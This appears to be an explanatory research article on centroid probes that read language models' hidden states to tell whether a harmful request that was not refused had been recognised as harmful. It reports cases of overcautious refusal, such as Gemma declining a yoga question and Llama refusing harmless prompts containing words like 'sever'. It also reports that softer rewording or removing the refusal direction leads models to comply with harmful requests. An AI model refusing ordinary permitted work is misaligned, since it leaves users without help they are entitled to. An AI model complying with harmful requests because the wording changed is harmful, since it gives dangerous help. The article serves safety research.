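# Centroid probing for harm recognition in language models

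## Recognising harm and refusing it as two separate steps

Centroid probing examines how a language model represents a request internally. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averages the internal numbers that each set produces, and checks which average a new request's numbers are closer to. Safety researchers use the method mainly to find out whether a model that failed to refuse a harmful request had internally marked it as harmful. Because probing requires access to the internal numbers, nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most of the models tested have 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers do not yet know whether the findings hold for much larger commercial systems.

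A model can refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, prepared three versions of each of 647 harmful requests, changing only how plainly they stated the aim. Google's Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the requests in their blunt form, 71 in a direct form and 340 in an indirect form. A request counted as answered if the model complied at least once in eight tries. Because an indirect request might also be a milder one that the model would be right to answer, Karne graded the replies against the original request. The model refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer one, and for 297 of those, two automated graders both rated at least one reply harmful. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, found a similar weakness in 16 models when they changed only a request's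 grammar.

### One answer, two possible failures

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to represent the request as harmful, and that representation has to lead to a refusal. In a *recognition failure*, the model complies because it does not represent the request as harmful. In a *decision failure*, the model represents the request as harmful but complies anyway. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, call the two "observationally indistinguishable" because both produce the same harmful reply. Further behavioural testing, such as measuring refusal rates for different wordings or languages, shows where and how often a model fails, but not which kind of failure occurred. Asking the model whether the request is harmful does not show this either, because the question is a new prompt that directs the model to consider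 harm in a way the original request did not.

Wrongly refused harmless requests are ambiguous in the same way. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3 8B refusing the question "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", which is about a trading strategy. The word "strangle" may have led the model to represent the question as violent, or it may have triggered a refusal even though the model represented the question as harmless.

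The difference matters most when repairing the model. A recognition failure calls for better representations, which usually means further training on the kind of request the model misreads. A decision failure calls for a stronger link between representation and refusal. Aziz and colleagues argue that a small amount of calibration in the affected language can be enough for this when the model already separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Each repair does little for the other failure, because calibration relies on an existing representation of harm, and training a model to recognise harm it already represents does not strengthen the link to refusal. Aziz and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a model represents the harm before choosing a repair. Safety monitors that read a model's internal activations can catch a decision failure but not a complete recognition failure,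 because in that case the activations contain no representation of the harm.

Real cases may fall between the two. A model can represent a request as somewhat harmful, but less harmful than the requests it normally refuses, and then comply. Karne observed something like this in Gemma, where the internal reading of harm fell as the wording became softer. One could describe this as partial recognition or as a refusal threshold that is too high, and we can't tell from a refusal rate which description is right.

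Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, treat any internal harm score as a mixture of two signals. One is the model's judgment of the request, based on features such as its topic and the act it asks for, and the other is the model's plan, meaning its propensity to refuse. Both signals depend on many of the same features, so a researcher cannot tell from the score alone how much of each it contains. A score that mostly reflects the plan will fall whenever the model is about to comply, and a researcher who reads it as a judgment of harm will conclude that the model failed to recognise the harm when it may have recognised it.

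### From request to reply inside the model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, commonly a few dozen. The vector for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*. Each layer adds something to the vector it receives and leaves the rest in place. For the token at position $t$ and layer $l$:

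$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}$$

The attention term brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP term (a small neural network inside the layer) transforms the information already at each token. Researchers call the running sum the *residual stream*. Because every layer adds to the same sum, a vector added at one layer carries forward to later layers. Experiments that alter hidden states rely on this.

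In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state of the third token can contain information about only the first three. A probe that reads a token partway through a request therefore has access to only part of that request. As Mishra and colleagues point out, the first hidden state that can represent the whole request is the one at its final token, the *last instruction token*.

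Chat models wrap each user message in a *chat template*, which puts a marker before the user's text and closing tokens after it. The closing tokens end the user's turn and usually open the assistant's. They are the same for every request, but their hidden states can carry information from the text before them. The model computes the first token of its reply from the last layer's hidden state at the final closing token, called the *last prompt token*, so that state must encode whatever inclines the model to begin with "Sorry". Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states at the last instruction token, which is the final token of the user's text, group mainly by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last prompt token group mainly by whether the model refuses.

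Refusal comes largely from later training. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They then train it further on example conversations and preferences between replies, teaching it to carry out ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, traced both stages in OLMo-3-7B, using intermediate versions released by its developer, Ai2. He compared directions in the hidden states by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The directions that separated moral from neutral text had almost reached their final pretraining position by the end of pretraining (0.999), and later training turned them once, to 0.757. The direction that separated refused from accepted requests was only weakly present in the pretrained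 model, with a similarity of 0.155 to its final form, compared with about 0.07 for the upper range of comparable random directions.

This model learned to distinguish moral content before developers added most of its refusal mechanism. Decision failures are therefore plausible, because a mechanism added late, from a limited set of examples, may connect poorly to what the model already represents. However, moral content in stories is broader than the harmfulness of a request, and the training history covers only one model.

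Researchers use a *probe* to find out what a hidden state contains. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from hidden states. The researcher collects hidden states for prompts with known labels, fits the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A centroid probe is simpler because it needs only the average hidden state of each class. The model's parameters stay fixed, and the probe plays no part in producing the reply.

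### The 2024 refusal direction

Much of the later work responds to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the hidden states of 128 harmful instructions and of 128 harmless ones, at every layer and at each of the chat template's closing tokens, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. From the resulting vectors, they chose the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and best induced it when added, with little other change in behaviour. To remove a direction $\hat{r}$ (scaled to length 1), they replaced every hidden state $x$ with $x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$, which deletes only the part of $x$ that lies along $\hat{r}$. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests then largely stopped refusing.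 Adding the vector at a single layer made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

Zhao and colleagues recount that many researchers read this direction as the model's idea of harm. This reading arose because Arditi and colleagues had sorted their prompts by whether the request was harmful, not by whether the model refused. The two sortings nearly coincide on plainly worded requests, so a difference of averages could reflect harm, refusal or both. The yoga reply also seemed to fit the harm reading, although refusals typically talk about danger once they have begun. On that reading, removing the direction made the model take a harmful request for a harmless one, and any answered request with a low value along it looked like a recognition failure. Arditi and colleagues were more careful,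 using "refusal direction" to describe what the vector does and allowing that it might represent "harm" or "danger" or have no simple meaning. Later studies, which Aziz and colleagues list, found that refusal involves more than one direction. Zhao and colleagues also changed the construction. Their refusal direction runs from the average of accepted prompts to the average of refused ones, and they measure a separate harmfulness direction from harmless prompts to harmful ones.

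### Information present, information used, and belief

A successful harm probe supports only the modest claim that information about harm is present in the hidden states. The words of a request contain much of this information, so a probe could do well on hidden states that merely preserved the vocabulary. A model may also compute something without using it afterwards. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this directly on models trained for language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some of the models were trained on control data in which a linguistic property, such as tense, could not help with the task. Probes recovered the property from those models about as well as from models trained on the ordinary data. A poor result is also hard to interpret because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, the information may be absent or the probe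 may be too simple to extract it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) observes that researchers often take good probe performance to mean that information is readable or extractable, and neither term implies that the model itself uses the information.

A probe measures what information is available in a representation, but it doesn't test whether the model uses that information to produce its output. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats this distinction as well established. To test use, a researcher has to change the hidden states and see whether the output changes, as Arditi and colleagues did. The researcher also has to specify which output, since a model could use information about harm to answer a question about ethics but not to decide whether to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson found a separation of this sort in OLMo-3. Removing the refusal direction cut the refusal rate on his test set from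 0.25 to zero, while the model's score on moral judgments hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75). Interventions also have a limit, because an added vector may push hidden states further than any ordinary prompt would. In that case, the experiment shows that the direction can change behaviour, but not that it does so when a user types a request.

Saying that the model *believes* a request is harmful is a stronger claim still. Researchers in this field often use the word, sometimes in a limited technical sense. Zhao and colleagues use "belief of harmfulness" to mean which group of hidden states a request falls into, measured by how much closer the request lies to the harmful average than to the harmless one. This measurement does not require the model to use the information.

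*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for counting a model's internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subject matter, and use. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. Neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone, because many structures inside a model could approximately satisfy either one. Applied to harm, the criteria would require a representation that sorts requests correctly, agrees with the model's related judgments (for example, about whether an answer could injure someone), works for fraud as well as weapons, and influences what the model does. A probe's high score on one set of prompts is evidence for the first requirement. Some philosophers would reject the whole approach, because many accounts define belief by how a system behaves across situations and require no particular internal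 representation.

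## How a centroid probe is built, scored and interpreted

A centroid probe requires labelled prompts, access to a model's hidden states and some averaging. It has no weights to fit, but the researcher still has to choose which prompts to average, which tokens and layers to read, and where to put the boundary. Each of these choices changes what a given score means.

### Two averages per layer

The researcher starts with a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues took their harmful prompts mainly from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two public collections of plainly worded harmful requests. Their harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions, and from XSTest, whose harmless requests contain alarming words such as "kill". They computed the averages mostly from harmful requests that the model had refused and harmless ones that it had accepted.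 The gap between these averages could therefore reflect either harm or refusal, as with the 2024 refusal direction. They used unusual test prompts to separate the two. For example, a harmful request that the model accepted should lie near the harmful average if the gap mainly reflects harm, and near the harmless average if it mainly reflects refusal.

Klerings and colleagues used only JailbreakBench, which contains 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on related subjects. They computed the averages from 70% of the prompts, all phrased as commands, and kept the rest for testing.

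The next step is to choose which tokens' hidden states to use. Zhao and colleagues used the last instruction token, whose hidden state can contain information from the whole request. That state also reflects the token itself, so the state for a request ending in a question mark may differ from the state for one ending in a noun for reasons unrelated to harm. Klerings and colleagues averaged the hidden states across token positions, which makes the result less dependent on any one token. However, the average gives early tokens, which reflect only the first few words, the same weight as later ones.

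For each layer $l$, the researcher then averages the hidden states of the $n$ prompts in each class to get the class *centroid*. For the harmful class:

$$\mu_{+}^{l} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{l}$$

The harmless centroid $\mu_{-}^{l}$ uses the same formula with the harmless prompts. Zhao and colleagues used 100 prompts per class to turn their probe into a detector of harmful requests. At that size, the random error in an average is about a tenth of the spread among individual prompts, so a modest dataset can give fairly stable centroids.

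### The harmfulness score

To score a new prompt, the researcher collects its hidden state $h^{l}$ at the same token or tokens and compares it with both centroids. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which depends on the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

The score at one layer is the similarity to the harmful centroid minus the similarity to the harmless one, and the *harmfulness score* is the average over all $L$ layers:

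$$s = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos(h^{l},\mu_{+}^{l}) - \cos(h^{l},\mu_{-}^{l})\right]$$

The probe labels a prompt harmful if its score is positive and harmless if it is negative. A positive score means that the prompt, averaged across layers, is closer in direction to the harmful centroid. Because cosine similarity ignores length, a layer with unusually long hidden states does not dominate the average.

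Klerings and colleagues took the method from Zhao and colleagues but made two changes. They averaged over tokens, and they *centred* the hidden states by subtracting the average of all training prompts at each layer before computing any similarity. Zhao and colleagues' formula has no centring step.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Klerings and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Last instruction token | Average over token positions |
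| Centring | None stated | Subtract the training mean at each layer |
| Harmful prompts for the centroid | Mainly refused requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench | JailbreakBench requests phrased as commands |
| Harmless prompts for the centroid | Accepted requests from Alpaca and XSTest | JailbreakBench requests on related subjects, phrased as commands |
| Threshold | Zero | Zero |

The two versions are different measurements, despite sharing a name. A score of 0.1 from one doesn't predict the other's score for the same prompt, and findings from one need to be retested with the other before anyone assumes they hold there.

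Averaging over every layer gives the earliest layers as much weight as the middle ones, even though the earliest layers have done little to combine the words of a request. Zhao and colleagues averaged over only layers 9 to 20 when they compared token positions, because their steering experiments had the strongest effects in the middle layers.

### What centring does to the formula

Centring simplifies the score considerably. Take a single layer, and suppose that the training set has as many harmful prompts as harmless ones. The training mean $m$ is then the midpoint between the centroids. Write $d = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$ for the harmfulness direction. Subtracting $m$ from each centroid gives:

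$$\mu_{+} - m = \tfrac{1}{2}d, \qquad \mu_{-} - m = -\tfrac{1}{2}d$$

The two centred centroids are exact opposites. Reversing a vector reverses the sign of its cosine similarity with anything else, so the score becomes:

$$s = \cos(h-m,\,d) - \cos(h-m,\,-d) = 2\cos(h-m,\,d)$$

The score at one layer is therefore twice a single cosine, and it runs from −2 to 2. Its sign depends only on whether $(h-m)\cdot d$ is positive. An ordinary nearest-centroid classifier, which picks the centroid at the shorter straight-line distance, has the same boundary:

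$$\lVert h-\mu_{-}\rVert^2 - \lVert h-\mu_{+}\rVert^2 = 2\,(h-m)\cdot d$$

At a single layer, the centred probe is a standard linear classifier. Its boundary is the flat surface halfway between the centroids, at right angles to the line joining them.

If one class is larger, the centred centroids still point in opposite directions, so the score is twice one cosine. But $m$ moves towards the larger class, and so does the boundary. With 300 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones, the boundary lies a quarter of the way from the harmless centroid to the harmful one, and the probe will label more borderline prompts harmful.

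The equivalence also no longer holds when the researcher averages scores over layers. Each layer's score is divided by that layer's distance $\lVert h^l-m^l\rVert$, which varies from prompt to prompt, so the average doesn't correspond to one flat boundary. A few layers with large scores can outweigh many with small scores of the opposite sign.

Without centring, the boundary at one layer passes through the origin, and "closer" means at a smaller angle. The centroid at the smaller angle may not be the nearest by distance if the centroids have different lengths. Uncentred scores can also be very small when all hidden states share a large common component, because every prompt then points in nearly the same direction as both centroids, and the score is the difference between two similarities close to 1.

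### A worked example with three numbers

Suppose each hidden state has only three numbers. The first is 10 for every prompt, the second tends to be higher for harmful prompts, and the third is zero in the training data. The harmful centroid is (10, 2, 0) and the harmless centroid is (10, −1, 0). With equally many prompts in each class, the training mean is (10, 0.5, 0).

Without centring, a harmful prompt at (10, 1.5, 0) has a cosine similarity of about 0.999 with the harmful centroid and 0.969 with the harmless one. Its score, the difference between the two similarities, is about 0.03. After centring, the prompt becomes (0, 1, 0) and the harmful centroid becomes (0, 1.5, 0). They point in the same direction, and the score is 2, the maximum. Centring does not change the positions of the prompt and centroids relative to each other, so the score of 0.03 does not indicate weak recognition.

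Now suppose that rewriting every prompt in a new surface form, perhaps another grammatical construction, adds (0, −1.2, 2) to each hidden state. The centroids don't change, because the researcher computed them from the original wording. The harmful prompt moves to (10, 0.3, 2), which is (0, −0.2, 2) after centring. Its cosine with the harmful centroid is $-0.2/\sqrt{0.2^2+2^2}$, or about −0.10, and its score is about −0.20. A harmless prompt that started at (10, −0.5, 0) now scores about −1.48.

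| Prompt | Hidden state | Uncentred score | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, original form | (10, 1.5, 0) | 0.03 | 2 |
| Harmless, original form | (10, −0.5, 0) | −0.03 | −2 |
| Harmful, new form | (10, 0.3, 2) | −0.005 | −0.20 |
| Harmless, new form | (10, −1.7, 2) | −0.06 | −1.48 |

In the new form, both versions of the probe still score the harmful prompt above the harmless one, but they score both prompts below zero and so label the harmful prompt harmless.

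### Ranking and threshold

In the new form, the probe has a perfect AUROC of 1 but an accuracy of 50%. *AUROC* is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, with 0.5 as chance, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Accuracy is the share of prompts on the correct side of the threshold.

AUROC measures whether the hidden states still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in the new form. Accuracy at zero measures whether the new prompts fall on the same side of the old boundary as training prompts of the same class. Reporting both helps when the prompts have only shifted together, because AUROC alone could miss the shift, and accuracy alone could suggest that the model no longer distinguishes harm in the new form.

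Moving the threshold to −0.8 would fix the example, but the researcher would need labelled prompts in the new form to find that value. Centring the new prompts on their own mean would also work if they have the same mix of harmful and harmless prompts as the training set. Their mean is then (10, −0.7, 2), and the two prompts again score 2 and −2. A different mix would shift the mean and misplace the boundary.

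The better measure for explaining a failure to refuse depends on how the model uses the information. If the model refuses only when represented harm reaches a roughly fixed level, a shift that moves a harmful prompt below that level could explain why the model complied, even with a perfect AUROC. If the model adjusts for surface form, the ranking measured by AUROC is the better guide. Neither measure shows which is the case, because the researcher chose the zero threshold and nothing ties it to the point at which the model refuses. Zhao and colleagues chose zero because it assigns each prompt to the closer centroid, but they doubt that it is ideal, since the clusters inside a model are likely to be fuzzy and overlap.

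The problem doesn't show up in test sets that contain only harmful prompts. If the new surface form had added 3 to the second number, every prompt, harmful or harmless, would have passed the threshold, and accuracy on the harmful prompts alone would have been 100%.

### Other linear probes

*Difference-in-means* is the closest relative of the centroid probe. It uses the same direction $d$, but scores a prompt by the dot product $h \cdot d$ and leaves the threshold to the researcher. At a single layer, the centred centroid probe differs only in dividing by the prompt's distance from the training mean, which can lose information. If the new surface form in the example had added (0, −1.2, 0), the two prompts would have become (0, −0.2, 0) and (0, −2.2, 0) after centring. Both point directly away from the harmful centroid, so both would score −2, whereas difference-in-means would still rank the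 harmful prompt higher. Exact ties are unlikely in real hidden states, which vary in thousands of directions, but dividing by distance always moves a prompt's score towards zero when the prompt lies far from the mean for reasons unrelated to harm.

*Logistic regression* is a linear probe whose weights are fitted to predict the training labels as well as possible. With several thousand weights and perhaps 200 training prompts, it can usually separate the training classes perfectly even if the labels are random. Researchers counter this by penalising large weights and testing on new prompts. The centroid probe has no weights to adjust in this way, so it is much less prone to fitting chance patterns in the training set.

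Averaging does not protect a centroid probe from systematic differences between the classes. Suppose that phrasing a request as a command adds a vector $g$ to its hidden state, and that 90% of the harmful training prompts are commands but only 30% of the harmless ones. The harmful centroid then contains $0.9g$ and the harmless centroid $0.3g$, so the harmfulness direction contains $0.6g$ along with whatever harm contributes. The probe will give commands higher scores whatever they ask for. More training data of the same kind would not help, because averaging removes random variation but preserves consistent differences. Any other feature that differs between the classes, such as topic, length or vocabulary, affects the direction in the same way. Zhao and colleagues warn that their detector can fail on prompts from unfamiliar sources.

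### Controls for what a probe has learned

The best-known control in probing research comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They were concerned that a powerful probe might learn a task itself, and that its accuracy would then be mistaken for evidence of information in the model. For a task such as labelling words as nouns or verbs, they built a *control task* by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeping that label wherever the word occurred, so a probe can do well only by memorising each word's label. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of "walk", which a probe could learn to label as a verb without using anything about its role in the sentence. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On noun-and-verb labelling, Hewitt and Liang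 found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which favours simple probes.

Later work disputed how much selectivity reveals. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but always has the same label in a control task, so the control rewards pure memorisation and does not resemble the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% accuracy on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real one. This made it the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that random labels must be absent from the representation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring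 how compactly the labels can be described given the hidden states, instead of measuring accuracy.

The usual control task does not test for the main risk with centroid probes of harm, which is that the probe detects some other property that predicts the labels. It tests whether the probe is flexible enough to learn arbitrary labels, and a centroid probe has little flexibility. Random labels also break the connection between the labels and surface features, so a probe that had learned to detect commands would do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones. Its high selectivity would not show that the representation encodes harm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* nevertheless treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the target property.

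A control is more informative if it preserves the shortcut that the probe may be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from earlier in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which preserved the link between position and success. Probes trained on the real labels beat the control probes by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A study of harm could shuffle labels only among prompts with the same topic or the same grammatical form. Any margin over that control would come from information beyond that topic or form.

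A *text-only baseline* checks whether the words in the prompts are enough to match the probe's accuracy. The researcher trains a simple classifier on the words of the same prompts, for example by counting how often each word occurs, and tests it on the same held-out prompts as the probe. If it matches the probe, the probe's accuracy gives no evidence that the model computed anything beyond which words the prompt contained. The baseline needs to be simple because a large text classifier may also understand the request. Zhao and colleagues compared their detector with Llama Guard 3, a language model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text, but this comparison does not serve the same purpose. As they point out, Llama Guard learned from a much larger and broader dataset, so any difference in accuracy could reflect the training data as well as the method.

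*Hard negatives* are harmless prompts that share the topic and vocabulary of harmful ones. Testing on them shows whether a probe is responding to alarming words. Including them in the training data also changes the centroids, because subtracting one centroid from the other largely cancels any feature that both classes share. Klerings and colleagues used the harmless half of JailbreakBench for both training and testing, and their probe reached an accuracy of around 70%. This test is harder than separating prompts on unrelated topics, such as bomb-making and baking, so a higher accuracy on easier negatives would not necessarily mean a better probe. Prompts matched on topic can still differ in other ways, such as length or sentence structure, which the researcher has to match separately.

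### Crossing the probe's label with the model's behaviour

To diagnose a failure, the researcher sets the probe's label beside what the model did. For a request that really is harmful, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Model refuses | Model complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe labels the request harmful** | Fits the account in which the model recognises harm and refuses because of it. Does not show that the refusal depended on the information the probe measures. | Possible decision failure. The probe may instead have responded to topic or wording, or the harm may be too weakly represented to trigger refusal. |
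| **Probe labels the request harmless** | The model may have refused because of a surface cue, or the probe missed harm that the model represents. | Possible recognition failure. The threshold may be wrong for this surface form, or the information may lie at a token or layer where the probe performs poorly. |

The same comparison works for harmless requests that a model refuses. A harmful label from the probe suggests that the model misclassified the request, while a harmless label suggests that something else triggered the refusal. In both cases, the researcher still has to rule out probe errors.

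The behavioural labels in the table also depend on how compliance is defined. Klerings and colleagues counted a model as complying if at least one of ten replies gave harmful help. The prompt's hidden states are the same for all ten attempts, since the model computes them before it samples a reply. A prompt that produces nine refusals and one harmful answer therefore has a single probe score, even though the model's behaviour varies. Counting that prompt as a decision failure is reasonable for measuring risk, but it overstates how consistently the model disregards the harm.

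### When correct readings support a diagnosis

Outside safety research, *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) sets out when a wrong action can be attributed to a system's decision rather than to its reading of the situation. The researchers studied 18 AI agents, which choose a series of actions and observe the results. Of these, 17 were fast systems that select an action from a list without writing out any reasoning. For each situation, the researchers asked a system what to do next and, separately, asked factual questions about the situation, such as whether the last action had succeeded. They call these questions probes, although the method uses no hidden states. For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions occurred in situations where the system answered every factual question correctly.

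Li and colleagues do not treat all of these as decision failures, because the questions might have left out a fact that the decision required. They group together all situations $S$ that share the same correct answers. If $G(s)$ is the set of correct actions in situation $s$, the questions are sufficient for that group only if:

$$\bigcap_{s \in S} G(s) \neq \varnothing$$

All situations in the group must share at least one correct action. Checking pairs of situations is not enough. If the correct actions are {a, b} in one situation, {b, c} in another and {a, c} in a third, every pair shares an action, but no action is correct in all three. Someone who knew every answer then still could not tell which action to choose.

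Whether the factual questions covered everything needed for the decision made a large difference. Li and colleagues generated 1,200 test situations in which the questions were sufficient by design. One commercial system, JEV, answered them almost perfectly and chose correctly every time when it received only the facts. Its accuracy fell to 79.1% when it had to work from the full history, and rose to 96.8% when its own earlier answers were added to that history. This is good evidence that the system failed to use information it could extract. In ordinary benchmark situations, however, giving the fast systems the correct answers usually improved accuracy by only 3 to 7 points. The questions there tested reading and often left out what the decision needed, such as the next sub-goal.

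For refusal, the condition requires that the harm label determine what the model should do. It does if the model should refuse every harmful request and answer every harmless one. But a dataset might label both a request for help with self-harm and a request for bomb-making instructions "harmful", even though the first may call for a supportive reply and the second for a flat refusal. If no single response suits both, a correct harm label isn't enough, and the researcher would also need a probe for the kind of harm.

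In the agent study, JEV answered the factual questions itself, whereas a centroid probe's label comes from a classifier that the researcher built. So a sufficient set of labels supports a diagnosis of decision failure only if the classifier also measures what its name suggests. Even then, as Li and colleagues note, meeting the condition does not show that the model uses those facts.

Errors in how behaviour is scored can also create apparent decision failures. Li and colleagues searched ahead in the simulators to check the actions marked wrong for GPT-6.1, their most accurate system, and found that many were as good as the official answer. When GPT-6.1 had every fact right but its action was marked wrong, the action was as good as the official one in 34% of cases in a household simulator and 96% in a text-based cooking game. A refusal study has the same weakness if its grader marks replies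 that contain nothing dangerous as harmful compliance.

### Asking the model for a verdict

A simpler approach is to ask the model whether a request is harmful. This needs no hidden states, so it works on commercial systems. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) did this before testing how well four commercial models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They gave each model harmful requests about weapons or cyberattacks and asked it to label each one 1 (harmful) or 0 (safe) and explain the label briefly, without answering the request. On one of their two datasets, 719 of the 720 labels were "harmful". They concluded that their jailbreak tests mainly measured whether safeguards hold, since the models already recognised the requests as harmful.

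Three features of the test make this result weaker than it appears. First, the team tested only harmful requests, so a model that labelled everything harmful would have scored 100%. Second, they counted a blocked or refused labelling attempt as a "harmful" label. When they sent the same requests without asking for a label, the provider's systems blocked every one for Claude Fable 5 before the model generated a reply. If those systems also blocked the labelling prompts, some of that model's "harmful" labels came from an external filter. Third, the models judged the plain requests without the jailbreak wording around them, and a model could recognise a plain request as harmful but miss the same aim inside a long fictional document.

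The wording of the question also matters. Timm and colleagues defined a harmful prompt as one that a responsible assistant should refuse, so their question combined judgments about harm and refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated the two more in one of their experiments. They described what the user wanted, asked "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual pattern, because a harmful request should produce a word of agreement and a harmless one a word of refusal. They had to vary the template between models because some of these small models answered the original request instead of the question.

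A direct question raises the subject of harm, so the model's answer can usefully differ from the probe's label for the original prompt. If the model answers that a request is harmful but the probe labels the original prompt harmless, the model may be able to recognise the harm but not do so unless asked. The probe may also have missed it, particularly if the prompt's surface form shifted the score, so the researcher should check the ranking within that form before concluding this. The direct question also needs controls, namely hard negatives, to show that the model does not call everything harmful, and the exact wording that succeeded in getting an answer.

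## Reading harmfulness and refusal at two points in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues found that a model's refusals depend heavily on the closing tokens of its chat template. With the full template, Llama 3 8B refused 96% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. Without the closing tokens, it refused only 58.9% of the same requests. Refusals also fell on the other two models in the study, from 100% to 85.3% on Llama 2 7B and from 98% to 81.3% on Qwen2 7B. Llama 2, for instance, refused to write a fake news article about a political candidate under the full template, but wrote one when the closing tokens were missing.

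The closing tokens add nothing to the user's request. Zhao and colleagues therefore hypothesised that a model represents the request's harmfulness by the end of the user's text and forms most of its refusal while processing the closing tokens.

Refusals may also have dropped because, without the tokens that open the assistant's turn, a model could simply continue the text instead of replying as an assistant. The study counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a rambling continuation counted as acceptance. All three models still refused more than half of the requests, so the closing tokens strengthen refusal but are not essential to it. The drop gave the researchers a reason to examine the two token positions separately, but the evidence for their hypothesis has to come from the hidden states.

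### Where the misbehaving prompts fall

Zhao and colleagues built their centroids from prompts on which the model behaved correctly and then scored those on which it misbehaved, separately at the last instruction token and at the last prompt token. Grouping by harmfulness and grouping by refusal lead to opposite predictions for the misbehaving prompts:

| Test prompts | If hidden states group by harmfulness | If hidden states group by refusal |
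|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model accepted | Closer to the harmful, refused centroid | Closer to the harmless, accepted centroid |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Closer to the harmless, accepted centroid | Closer to the harmful, refused centroid |

The average scores matched the harmfulness column at the last instruction token on all three models, and the refusal column at the last prompt token. The refusal pattern appeared in early layers on Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers on Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues tentatively attributed this difference to Llama 2 being a weaker model.

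They also checked the two tokens before the last instruction token and all the closing tokens, averaging over the middle layers. The last instruction token was the only position where both kinds of prompt on which the model misbehaved were grouped by harmfulness in every model. This is a little surprising, since the model usually has access to nearly the whole request one token earlier. The model may combine its information about the request at the final token. The identity of that token may also contribute to the score.

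Models also make the opposite error and refuse harmless prompts. Llama 3 refused to answer "What's the easiest way to sever my employment with a company?", apparently because of the word "sever", and then suggested talking to a career counsellor. That suggestion makes sense only if the model understood that the question was about leaving a job. Zhao and colleagues' plot of individual prompts on Llama 2 fits this reading, since the harmless prompts that the model refused had clearly negative harmfulness scores. If those scores are right, the model already represents such prompts as harmless, so teaching it that they are harmless would target the wrong step. The fault would be in whatever lets an alarming word trigger a refusal.

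The choice of prompts weakens both halves of this result. All the refused harmless prompts came from XSTest, and the harmless centroid included accepted XSTest prompts, so the test prompts shared a source with the centroid they resembled. The XSTest examples printed in the study are questions ("How do I...", "What's the..."), while its plain harmful examples are commands such as "create a guide". A probe that had learned only to tell questions from commands could have put the refused XSTest prompts on the harmless side.

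The harmful prompts raise a similar problem. Models refuse nearly everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench under the full template, so to find accepted requests for the last prompt token, Zhao and colleagues also used Sorry-Bench, a broader dataset that covers 44 categories of risk. Accepted requests were easier to find for the last instruction token, because they could include requests that a model accepted only after the closing tokens were removed. The accepted harmful prompts at the two positions may therefore have come from different mixtures of datasets. If so, they would lie closer to the harmful centroid at the last instruction token than at the last prompt token partly because only those at the last instruction token shared its source. Scoring one fixed set of prompts at both positions would settle this. The Llama 2 plot comes closest, since each point in it has both scores, and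 many of its accepted harmful prompts have positive harmfulness scores.

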